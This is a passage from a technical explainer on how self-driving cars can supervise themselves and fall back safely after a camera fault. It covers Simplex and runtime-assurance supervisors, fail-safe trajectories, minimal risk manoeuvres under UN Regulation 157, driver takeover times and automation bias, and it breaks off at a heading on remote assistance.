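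The experiment measured how well people rescued a failing system, not how many crashes each setting would cause overall, so it does not show that a car should miss hazards to keep its driver alert. The drivers also had to watch for failures, which ISO/SAE's definition of Level 3 does not require. In a car without a driver, false stops matter only for their effect on passengers and following traffic. If the car still relies on a person, *R* should also include how much each needless stop may reduce that person's attention at the next real emergency.

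## Building a supervisor and a fallback that works without the sensor

A car can act on these calculations only if it has a supervisor that engineers trust more than the driving software, and a safe fallback for the supervisor to switch to. Both must keep working when the camera fails. Control engineers have studied such supervisors for decades, but many designs assume that the sensors are reliable.

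### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, high-assurance controller that engineers can trust. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, the high-performance controller controls the vehicle in normal operation. It may be complex or learned from data, and it has no safety guarantee. The high-assurance controller performs less well but is meant to stabilise the vehicle and keep it safe. A decision module monitors the vehicle's state and the high-performance controller's proposed actions. If an action could lead to danger, the module switches to the high-assurance controller, and it switches back once the vehicle is safe and stable.

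In a self-driving car, the trusted controller might only brake to a halt while staying in lane. It can prevent a collision only if it takes over early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the trusted controller can keep the vehicle safe from that state onward. For a car approaching a stationary object and able to brake at 6 m/s², a state is recoverable if the gap is at least *v*²/12, or 24.1 m at 17 m/s.

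The decision module checks the state only at intervals, so a common method shrinks the recoverable set by the largest possible change in state before the next check. Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the driving software can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. By the next check, the car could travel another 1.7 m and reach 17.3 m/s. It would then need 3.5 m for the brake delay and 24.9 m to stop. The module should therefore switch to the fallback when the gap falls below about 30 m. In the braking case, a coasting car would reach that point after 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds without this margin.

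In real traffic, the recoverable set is much harder to work out. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts existing methods into three groups: algebraic conditions engineers derive in advance, proofs the computer constructs during the drive, and fixed approximations of the safe region. Algebraic conditions take almost no computing time, but they can make the car switch needlessly if the underlying safety proof covers only a small region. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead calculates the car's *reachable set*, which is everywhere the car could go in the next few moments. The supervisor switches if that set touches an obstacle or overlaps another vehicle's reachable set.

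### Doer/checker and runtime assurance

In the *doer/checker* pattern, a complex "doer" produces the commands and a simpler "checker" blocks any that break a rule, such as a minimum gap to the object ahead. Because the checker doesn't have to drive, engineers can keep it simple enough to test thoroughly. But a car moving at 30 m/s keeps rolling after a command is blocked, so the pattern works for driving only if another component can then stop the car. Simplex adds that component.

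Runtime assurance systems monitor an unverified controller and intervene when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. Engineers disagree about how far they need to verify such a backup. Some put most of their effort into verifying the backup, the monitor and the decision logic, so that they can use an advanced controller that current certification methods cannot cover. Others do not assume that the backup is safe. For a car with a failed sensor, the case for verifying the backup in advance is strong, because there may be no time to check it on the road.

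Runtime assurance can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. Zheng and colleagues describe a *minimally invasive filter*, which picks the command closest to the one the driving software wants, provided that the safety margin does not shrink too fast:

*B*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *B*(now)

*B* is the safety margin and γ is the largest fraction of it that the car may use up in one step. In the braking case, *B* is the gap minus the stopping distance, which after half a second of braking is 50.8 − 24.1 = 26.7 m. With γ = 0.1 and ten steps a second, the car may lose up to 2.7 m of margin in the next step. Coasting at 17 m/s uses only 1.7 m, so the filter permits it. After about 0.6 seconds of coasting, the margin has fallen to 17 m and the filter starts to brake. After another 0.7 seconds, the margin is 8.5 m and the car is braking at just under 3 m/s².

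This avoids the problem that Nolte and colleagues raised about supervisors that can only switch. However, if engineers choose the margin function badly, an aggressive cut-in by another car can leave the filter with no command that satisfies the rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore expect cars to combine both methods, using filters for small corrections and a full switch when no acceptable correction exists.

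### When the supervisor reads the same camera

The filter in this example relies on the suspect camera for the object's distance. Simplex has the same weakness. Its original purpose was to protect against faults in the controller's software, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), and its guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the decision module both execute correctly. Even then, they can respond to an object that does not exist.

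If the camera reports a false object 60 m ahead, a Simplex supervisor that relies on the camera will calculate that the car is running out of room and force it to brake. If the driving software then commands less braking, the supervisor, which is the most trusted component in the car, will override it because of the camera's error. If the camera instead misses a stalled van, the driving software and the supervisor will both treat the road as clear, and the supervisor will not intervene.

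A supervisor needs a separate source of data, because better logic cannot make up for the lack of one. Suppose the camera misses one stationary vehicle in 1,000. A supervisor that uses the same images will miss it too, so the combined miss rate is still one in 1,000. If the supervisor has its own radar, which detects 95% of such vehicles, the combined rate falls to one in 20,000, provided that the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons.

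Aslam and colleagues include a separate fallback for perception. It groups lidar points into clusters and applies fixed geometric rules, for example that a rectangle is a vehicle and a cylinder is a pedestrian. When a monitor detects that a scene lies outside the neural networks' training data, the system switches to this simpler method. The fallback does not need the camera, so it would still work with a dirty lens, but it would fail if the lidar did. Its rules also don't cover a person lying in the road, as in one of their tests, because that person does not look like an upright cylinder. If the fallback's only task is to stop the car safely, it should brake for any solid cluster in the car's path, whatever its shape.

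The supervisor must also receive the monitor's findings, or it will keep calculating the recoverable set as if the camera still covered the road. One group of methods in the review by Zheng and colleagues places imaginary obstacles in the area a failed sensor no longer covers, so the planner treats the blind spot as occupied. This works well for the lane-change case, because the car will not move into a lane it must treat as occupied. If the car is already straddling the line, though, imaginary vehicles on both sides would rule out every move out of that position. The supervisor would then have to compare probabilities, as described earlier.

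### Reactive and proactive planning

Zheng and colleagues divide planning for faults and surprises into two kinds. In *reactive* planning, the car first identifies what has gone wrong and then applies a prepared response. In *proactive* planning, the car plans for several possibilities before it knows which one is true.

Their notation describes a car by its state *x* (such as position and speed), its command *u* and a *mode* σ. In the braking case, σ is either "camera sound" or "camera faulty". Each mode has its own set of safe states. A simple reactive supervisor follows this rule:

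*u* = the normal command if *V*_σ(*x*) ≥ δ, and otherwise the backup command for mode σ

*V* measures how far the car is from danger in that mode, and δ is a buffer. A car travelling at 30 m/s that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 127.5 m to stop. If its camera reliably covers 150 m, *V* is 22.5 m. If the camera then fails and the other sensors cover only 60 m, *V* drops to −67.5 m, so the change of mode alone takes the car from safe to unsafe.

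Detection delay is a serious weakness of reactive methods, because none of them can help if the car finds the fault only after a collision has become unavoidable. Many of these methods assume that the car recognises a fault instantly, but Zheng and colleagues point out that real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, and the supervisor may respond late or keep switching between modes.

A proactive planner prepares a tree of possible futures. The branches share a first stretch, or *trunk*, and separate only when the car can tell which future it is in:

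*u*_k^b = *u*_k^b′ for every time step *k* before τ(*b*, *b*′)

Here *b* and *b*′ are two branches, and τ is the first moment at which the car's evidence can distinguish them. Until then, the car has to give the same command in both, because it can't tell which branch it is in. Each branch must also be safe by itself.

In the braking case, one branch stops for a real object and the other returns to 20 m/s if the object is false. Braking at 2 m/s² is a suitable trunk. As calculated earlier, the car can do this for 2.8 seconds and still stop in time by braking hard. If the object proves false, the car will have lost only 5.6 m/s. In the lane-change case, the trunk is a path that stays inside the old lane until the car has evidence about the new one. Once the car has crossed the line, there may no longer be a trunk that leaves both choices open.

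If the trunk is too short, the car may commit to one branch before it has enough evidence. A longer trunk slows the car down because it has to keep driving in a way that suits every possibility. Some planners find the latest safe branching time by calculating the point of no return, when one of the alternatives would become impossible.

Planners can also treat a question as settled when one answer becomes probable enough. Zheng and colleagues use 95% as an example for predicting whether a neighbouring car will cut in. That would be too low in the braking case. With the figures used earlier, a 95% probability that the camera is faulty still leaves a 2.5% chance that the object is real, above the 1% threshold for releasing the brakes. The car should keep planning for both possibilities for longer.

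Zheng and colleagues found that engineers handle a car's internal faults, including sensor failures, mostly with reactive methods, but increasingly use proactive ones for the behaviour of other road users. They attribute this to faults being abrupt and binary, and requiring the car to stabilise itself or stop at once. That explanation fits a cut cable or a burst tyre better than a dirty lens, as their own remark about gradual and ambiguous faults suggests. When a monitor gives a 90% probability that a camera is faulty, the fault is uncertain in much the same way as whether another driver will yield, and a shared trunk would suit it for the same reasons.

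*Contingency model predictive control* is the main technique for planning this way. Ordinary model predictive control plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. The contingency version calculates a normal plan and a backup plan together and requires both to begin with the same command. In an early example by Alsterda and colleagues, described in the review, a car turning left plans for both a normal and a slippery road surface, then follows whichever plan matches the grip it measures. Recent versions run within tens of milliseconds in simulation and on test vehicles, but the computing load grows quickly with the number of alternative plans.

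One experiment in the review comes close to the problem of suspect perception. Sinha and colleagues built a system in which a fast test flags strange scenes and a slower language model then works out how to respond. While the language model runs, a branching planner keeps the fallback paths feasible. They tested the system on simulated cars with perception failures and on drones during landing. The same arrangement could give a monitor time to confirm a camera fault. The car would have fewer actions to choose from during the wait, but it would not have to trust the first alarm.

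### Fail-safe trajectories

A car can also keep an emergency plan ready at all times. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, gave a BMW a method that works in four steps:

1. The normal planner proposes a movement, such as continuing at the same speed.
2. The software predicts everywhere that other road users could legally go, and finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment in the proposed movement at which a safe escape still exists.
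3. From that moment it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, which brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
4. If all this succeeds, the car may carry out the new plan. If not, it continues with the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe ending.

A car that starts at a standstill therefore has a verified fallback at every moment. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies a similar rule to each behaviour separately, so the part of the software that proposes a lane change must also supply a fail-safe path for it. If the monitor raised an alarm during the lane change, the car would already have a path to return to its lane or finish the change.

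Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car, a BMW, accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam vehicle without reacting to it, and the fail-safe trajectory then stopped the car just short of the foam vehicle. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in about 45 m ahead and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three experiments they describe in detail.

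Pek and Althoff also estimated how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and the software later checked the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, it ran 6,157 checks and failed to find a new safe plan in 101 of them, or 1.6%. They judged 47 of these interventions justified and 54 unjustified.

| Justified | Checks | Unjustified | Checks |
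|---|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Software did not know who had right of way | 33 |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Numerical failure in the planning software | 14 |
| Pedestrian stepped into the road | 3 | A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 |

More than half of the interventions would therefore have been false overrides. Most would have been mild, since the software ran four or five checks a second and several failed checks in a row could belong to one event. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. None of these interventions happened on the road, so the figures do not show how the drivers behind would have reacted.

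The method assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. If the camera misses a van, the fail-safe trajectory may lead into it. If the camera has been faulty for several seconds, the stored plan was also calculated from false images. A car could reduce this risk by calculating a second fail-safe trajectory without the camera's data. This plan would usually make the car drive more slowly and cautiously, because it would have to allow for more unknown space, but it would be ready when the monitor raised the alarm.

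The emergency plan's braking rate also affects normal driving. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler stop takes longer, so the car has to predict further ahead and becomes more cautious even when nothing is wrong. Its evaluation used braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise.

### Slowing to match the remaining sensors

The mildest fallback is degraded operation at a speed that suits the sensors the car still has. If those sensors reliably cover a distance *R*, the car takes *t* seconds to react and it brakes at *a*, the highest safe speed satisfies

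*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = *R*

With a range of 60 m, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop within that range is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. It travels 10 m before it starts to brake and 50 m while braking.

| Reliable range | Highest speed when braking at 4 m/s² | Highest speed when braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
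| 60 m | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 100 m | 26.4 m/s (95 km/h) | 31.8 m/s (114 km/h) |

These speeds apply to stationary obstacles on a dry road. If a vehicle might be approaching in the same lane, the car has to go more slowly, because both vehicles are closing the distance between them.

The car needs time to slow to the calculated speed. A car moving at 30 m/s when its camera fails travels 15 m before it reacts and another 62.5 m while slowing to 20 m/s at 4 m/s². The total, 77.5 m, exceeds the 60 m range of its remaining sensors. If a stationary object were 60 m ahead when the camera failed, the car would hit it at 23 m/s while braking at this rate. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to 13 m/s.

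The car may still have useful evidence about this stretch of road from before the failure. If a cable came loose a moment ago, the last good images show whether anything stationary was in the way. If dirt built up over ten minutes, the car cannot rely on its recent images, and it has more reason to brake hard as soon as its other sensors detect something.

### Ways of stopping

If slowing down is not enough, the car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 m, so the car needs a path to follow for some time after the fault.

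| Fallback | What it needs | What speaks for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded operation | Sensors that cover the direction of travel | Keeps the car moving with the traffic and lets it reach a better place to stop | Another fault |
| Stop in lane | Lane position and some view ahead | Quick, with no need to cross another lane | Traffic from behind |
| Stop on the shoulder | A view to the side and rear, and a free shoulder | Takes the car out of the traffic | Collision on the way across |
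| Blind stop | Motion sensors and a stored path | Works without any view of the road | Drifting out of lane, or an obstacle in the way |

All four also need working brakes, steering and electrical power. Mercedes-Benz, for example, fits duplicate braking and steering components in cars with its Drive Pilot system.

The blind stop is for the worst case, in which the car loses all its external sensors at once. The car follows the last path it stored before the failure and estimates its position from its movements, a method called *dead reckoning*. Jonasson, Rogenfelt and colleagues (2020), in *Inertial Navigation and Position Uncertainty During a Blind Safe Stop*, tested these estimates with a Volvo XC90, using four wheel-speed sensors, a steering sensor and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.

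The inertial unit is important because when the researchers estimated the car's path from wheel speeds alone, the result drifted unacceptably far from the true position. A slightly wrong tyre radius causes a steady error, and braking makes the tyres slip, so the wheels turn more slowly than the car's speed implies. Since braking can only make a wheel turn too slowly, the researchers used the faster front wheel and the faster rear wheel.

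In the tests, a person steered while the car braked at about 5 m/s² on dry, high-grip asphalt, on straights, on hills, in bends and during lane changes. The researchers then compared the estimated position with the one measured by a precise satellite and inertial instrument. The errors grew markedly when the starting speed was above 70 km/h. After a stop from 120 km/h in a bend, the sideways uncertainty was large compared with the width of a motorway lane, and the researchers considered the estimate too imprecise to be safe.

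Speed matters so much because a faster car travels farther before it stops, and a small error in direction grows with distance. Braking at 5 m/s², a car takes 111 m to stop from 120 km/h. If its estimated heading is wrong by one degree throughout, it ends up 1.9 m to one side. From 70 km/h, it stops in 38 m and the same error puts it only 0.7 m to one side. The bicycle model of the car's handling also becomes less accurate in sharp turns.

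These tests measured how well the car could estimate its position, but the car never steered itself blind. The test car also had no sensor for pitching motion, one of the six inertial measurements, so the researchers took it from the reference instrument. A production car would need its own sensor. Even a perfect position estimate could not reveal a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the sensors failed.

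A car can prepare to stop without its sensor by limiting its speed before anything goes wrong. *Vehicle Safe Stop* (European Patent Office, 2020), a patent application, describes a system that uses the predicted path and an acceptable deviation from it to calculate a speed limit and a braking rate that should keep the car within that deviation. Such a car would slow down for narrow or curved roads, where it has less room for error, and would lose some time on each one to guard against a failure that might never happen.

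### Rules for minimal risk manoeuvres

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which require a driver to be available to take over. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car must slow down in its lane, or on a suitable path if it cannot detect the lane markings, and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods, for example to get the driver's attention, or if the car or the automated system has a severe failure. It must turn on its hazard lights when the manoeuvre starts. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 international standard, provides a common framework for these manoeuvres and covers the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop in lane.

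The 4 m/s² limit does not apply to braking for an imminent collision, which the UN regulation treats separately as an emergency manoeuvre. The car in the braking case may therefore brake at 6 m/s² while there is good reason to believe the object is real. If the monitor then detects a camera fault, the supervisor could turn the emergency braking into a minimal risk manoeuvre at 4 m/s². From 17 m/s the car would stop in 36 m, about 15 m short of the reported object. This would avoid the collision if the object were real and at the reported distance, and give the driver behind more time if it were not, but it would still leave the car standing in its lane.

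### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car is most dangerous where other drivers don't expect one. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 m/s takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a car that has stopped in the lane, that driver needs to see it from at least 120 m away. If the car is moving at 15 m/s, the driver only needs to slow to that speed, and about 41 m is enough. On a motorway with a sharp bend, a crest or fog, driving slowly can therefore be much safer than stopping, as long as the car's remaining sensors can support that speed.

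The supervisor should choose where the car stops as well as how hard it brakes, because some places are bad to stop in, such as a level crossing, a tunnel, or a junction where the car would block an ambulance. Driving 200 m to a lay-by at 15 m/s means relying on reduced sensors for about 13 seconds, which is short compared with the many minutes a broken-down car may spend in a live lane.

Moving to a safer place has risks too. If the car has to cross a lane and its rear camera is broken, it faces the same problem as in the lane-change case, so it may be safer to stay in lane and slow down gradually. The car also has to know what is immediately around it, or it may do further harm, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023 when it pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. A car with no working external sensors should begin stopping promptly, because it gains nothing by continuing.

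Engineers have to decide in advance how the car should respond to each fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled this choice for an invented driverless car with eight external sensors. Their starting policy allowed the car to continue in a degraded mode after a sensor, computer, network or power fault. It required a stop after a steering or braking failure, or if messages between components arrived too late.

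Under that policy, the car passed a test of its overall abilities after each fault. But a car can have enough sensors in total and still have too few pointing the right way, and in six situations this one failed a stricter test that checked the front, rear, left and right separately. The worst was losing the radar in urban fog, when the car could no longer measure the speed of objects in front of it well enough.

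Ferreira and Fallahi then let each of five sensing faults (camera failure, lidar failure, radar failure, misalignment and dirt) lead to either degraded driving or a stop, which gave 32 possible policies. Only four passed both tests. All four required the car to stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure, but allowed either response to misalignment and dirt. Stopping for all five faults also reduced the need for spare sensors. When the researchers removed sensors one at a time, the number of additional failures in the directional test fell from 292 to 73 under this policy.

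These results depend on figures invented to demonstrate the method. The car had to keep 70% of its normal perception ability for degraded driving but only 50% for a stop, which made stopping easier to allow. The model also leaves out the danger of standing in traffic, and its cost estimates exclude towing and interrupted journeys. A manufacturer that used the model without adding these factors might remove a sensor that could have kept the car out of a live lane. Still, the choice of fallback determines which sensors the car needs, so engineers should decide on both together.

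Some faults, such as dirt on a lens, should not have one fixed response. If the dirt covers a corner of one side camera on a quiet road, the car can slow down and try to clean the lens. If it covers the front camera while the car is moving at 30 m/s and the radar reaches only 60 m, the car should slow to 20 m/s at once and then look for somewhere to stop. If the radar fails as well, the car should stop immediately.

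### Returning to normal driving

A supervisor can quickly hand control back once a problem caused by traffic has passed. Pek and Althoff's car returns to normal driving as soon as it can verify a new plan, even partway through a fail-safe trajectory. After a sensor fault, a verified plan is not enough to justify handing control back, because the verification may rely on data from the faulty sensor.

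The camera should therefore first pass the check it failed. Passing it several times in a row adds little evidence, because repeated results from one check, like repeated alarms, are rarely independent. It is better to wait until the car has driven past several objects that the radar can also detect, and compare the two sensors' results.

Zheng and colleagues warn that supervisors that intervene close to a safety boundary can switch rapidly back and forth, so hysteresis is useful here too. In the Simplex example, the supervisor takes over when the gap falls below 30 m. If it returned control at 31 m, the driving software might bring the gap back under 30 m within a fraction of a second. Returning control at 45 m, and only if the gap is steady or growing, would prevent most of this switching.

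Once the camera passes these tests, the car can raise its speed in stages. If other sensors have confirmed the camera's results out to 100 m, the car can drive at up to 26 m/s, according to the earlier table.

The rules are stricter after a complete stop. Under UN Regulation 157, the system must switch itself off at the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car may not move off again without manual input, and the driver can turn automated driving back on only after restarting the vehicle. Restarting may clear a software fault, but it won't clean a dirty lens, so the monitor still has to test the camera before the system can use it. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, a person in a remote control centre can take over when the car cannot resolve a problem, and the car regains control only after that person confirms the problem is over.

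## Handing the decision to a person

When a self-driving car can no longer rely on its camera, handing the decision to a person is attractive because they can see the road without it. How much they can help depends on where they are looking when the fault appears and how many seconds they have to respond before the manoeuvre must be made.

### Three roles

| Role | What the person can see | What the person can do during the manoeuvre |
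|---|---|---|
| Driver who must watch the road (Level 2) | The road and mirrors, if attentive | Brake, steer or accelerate at once |
| Driver who may look away until called (Level 3) | Perhaps a film, then the road after looking up | Take over after a takeover request |
| Remote worker | Whatever the car transmits, possibly including the faulty camera's images | Answer a question or authorise a plan |

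The first role is by far the most common. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 28% of new vehicles worldwide had Level 2 systems in 2024. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) reports that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

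In the braking case, a driver looking ahead can see whether an object is on the road, but may not know that the lens is dirty. In the lane-change case, the driver has to check a mirror, and has no particular reason to do so until the car raises an alert. In either case, a Level 3 driver may first have to put down a phone and look up.

### How long a takeover takes

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. In one collection of 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations, and demanding activities such as reading tended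 to slow them down.

Takeover times are also skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. If they follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, about 36% of drivers would respond within two seconds, 93% within five and 99.8% within ten.

The driver's first input does not end the danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept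 falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

Most of these drivers had chosen to intervene, so they had probably already noticed the problem. A driver who has been watching a film is likely to do worse. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers' visual attention took at least 15 seconds to return to its normal driving pattern.

Supervising drivers can also fail to respond at all. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 76 people supervised an apparently automated Volvo on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Some drivers hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel, although the researchers had told them that the system might not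 handle objects in the lane. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded.

In experiments where the car ignored an obstacle, about a third of drivers crashed and the rest avoided it. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, but drivers gave their ratings afterward, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

To study the effect of practice, Nkusi and colleagues ran two simulator studies in which 45 people drove the same city route five times with a Level 2 system. In one study, the system worked flawlessly until it failed without warning. In the other, it had sometimes announced that it was reaching its limits and asked the driver to take over. Drivers who had received these requests intervened better when the system failed without warning. The researchers still found the number of critical responses alarming, even though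 the car tracked the drivers' gaze and warned them when they looked away for too long.

### The transition period in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a timetable for handing control from an automated lane-keeping system to the driver. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, and add a sound, a vibration or both |
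| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the request and include a vibration or similar physical signal |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |

The car can start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but a single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. After an isolated camera fault, the car therefore normally has to keep driving during the transition period, although it may slow down. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, it travels 361 m in a ten-second transition period. Stopping at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 m. The car needs other sensors that can cover this distance, or it must reduce its speed.

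Ten seconds is within the range of 5 to 15 seconds that Liang and colleagues found in studies recommending a time budget. They calculated that these recommendations allowed an average of 6 seconds beyond the driver's takeover time. Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to regain control, but perhaps not to fully understand the traffic again.

Two seconds is too little time for a driver to take over. If the car in the braking example released its brakes and waited two seconds for the driver, it would have 17 m left and need 24 m to stop. Even if the driver braked hard immediately after that, the car would hit a real object at about 9 m/s. Some systems give the driver even less time. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving their lanes.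 Alerts also came too late to be useful in some of the Tesla crashes that US regulators investigated.

Under the UN regulation, any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The car may end the manoeuvre only if the imminent risk of collision has passed or the driver has switched the system off. The risk is "imminent" if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the collision.

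In the braking example, when the lens alarm arrives, the car needs to brake at only 2.8 m/s² to stop before the object. The risk is no longer imminent under this definition, so the car may ease its braking to 3 m/s² without knowing whether the object is real. If it released the brakes completely, the risk would become imminent again after about 1.3 seconds.

### Which overrides can involve a person

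The measured times suggest a division based on how long the car can safely wait:

| Time available | Typical decision | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | Ease or reapply the brakes, or steer back into the old lane | The car |
| 2 to 10 seconds | Slow to a speed the remaining sensors can support | The car, while alerting the driver |
| Over 10 seconds | Continue the trip manually or choose a better place to stop | The driver, with an automatic stop if nobody responds |
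| Car already stopped safely | Clean the lens or authorise the car to move off | A driver or remote worker |

An attentive driver may respond in under two seconds, so the car should accept the driver's help in an emergency but should not depend on it to stay safe.

Drivers are also better at correcting some mistakes than others. Most drivers on the test track avoided an obstacle that the car had missed. In the simulator experiment by Paula and colleagues, only 7 of 32 drivers cancelled a false emergency stop. A person is therefore a more useful backup when the car has failed to brake than when it has braked for nothing. Similarly, under the UN regulation, a driver who brakes harder than the system always overrides it, while pressing the accelerator may or may not override it. The car can also reduce or block a driver's input that would create an imminent risk of collision.

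### Automation bias

A person who has time to decide may still follow the machine's mistake. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its silence, despite evidence that it is wrong. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) studied how pilots used checklists in a simulated engine emergency. An automated checklist wrongly advised some pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026).

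In later work, Mosier and other researchers distinguished errors of *commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of *omission*, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Drivers who trusted the Volvo to avoid the garbage bag made an error of omission. A driver who pressed the accelerator because a display wrongly called a real object a "false obstacle" would make an error of commission.

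Experience offers limited protection against automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In a 1998 study, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. A 2017 review found the bias even when people had only one task, so divided attention cannot fully explain it.

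Researchers disagree about whether this bias comes from saving the effort of checking the evidence or from trusting the system too much. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that these explanations describe two forms of the bias. Some people never look at the contrary evidence, while others see it and defer to the machine anyway. Showing the radar's result next to the camera's on a car's display could therefore help a driver who would otherwise not check, but might not change the mind of one who believes the computer knows best.

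People may also trust an algorithm too little after seeing it make a mistake, rejecting its advice even when it performs better than they do. A driver who has had several false camera alarms might therefore ignore a correct one.

### Designing the alert

An alert to the driver could include which sensor has failed, what the car is doing and what the driver should do. The UN regulation doesn't require the alert to identify the sensor, but it requires a signal for any failure that affects the system's ability to meet its requirements and, during a takeover request, a picture of hands on a steering wheel.

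Drivers may want to know why the car is asking them to take over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that appeared to drive itself through real traffic jams but was driven by a hidden person. Understanding why the car had requested a takeover was one of the main themes in the assessors' spoken comments. They were experts and mostly kept watching the road, so ordinary drivers may have different needs.

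Naming the sensor helps most when the driver can tell from the name where to look. "Rear camera blocked" gives a driver who is changing lanes a reason to check the mirror. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) makes a similar case for warnings that direct attention to a specific place, since making a driver aware of a hazard may not be enough. A sound from behind the driver could direct attention there faster than text.

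When the driver has only a few seconds to respond, the alert should give one instruction and explain later. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping the person analyse the situation. An urgent instruction should therefore do little harm if the monitor is wrong. For example, the alert could say "Hold the wheel and look ahead" but not "False obstacle, accelerate." When there is more time, the car can present the evidence: "Front camera blocked. Radar sees nothing ahead. Braking gently."

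The car also needs a plan for a driver who does not respond. The UN timetable ends in a minimal risk manoeuvre, but a driver who has been asleep may need more time than it allows. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), drivers lay back at 45 degrees and some had permission to sleep. To hand over control, the car raised the seat and gave a spoken request, then repeated a warning tone every five seconds. The tone became continuous after 25 seconds, and the car came to a standstill after 30. This works only if the car can drive safely for those 30 seconds without the failed sensor.

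Repeated false alerts make drivers respond less well to real ones. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake a genuine takeover request for a false alarm if it arrives long before they can see any problem. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example would produce about 3.6 false alarms an hour, so it should send its alarms to the supervisor instead of the driver. The car could alert the driver once a second check has confirmed the fault, or as soon as it needs to change what it is doing.

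One bad experience may not reduce a driver's trust for long. In a Level 3 simulator study, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), drivers' trust fell immediately after an automation failure but fully recovered over time. This is reassuring if the failure was a rare false alarm, but if it revealed a real weakness in the car, the drivers' caution may have faded too soon.

### Remote assistance

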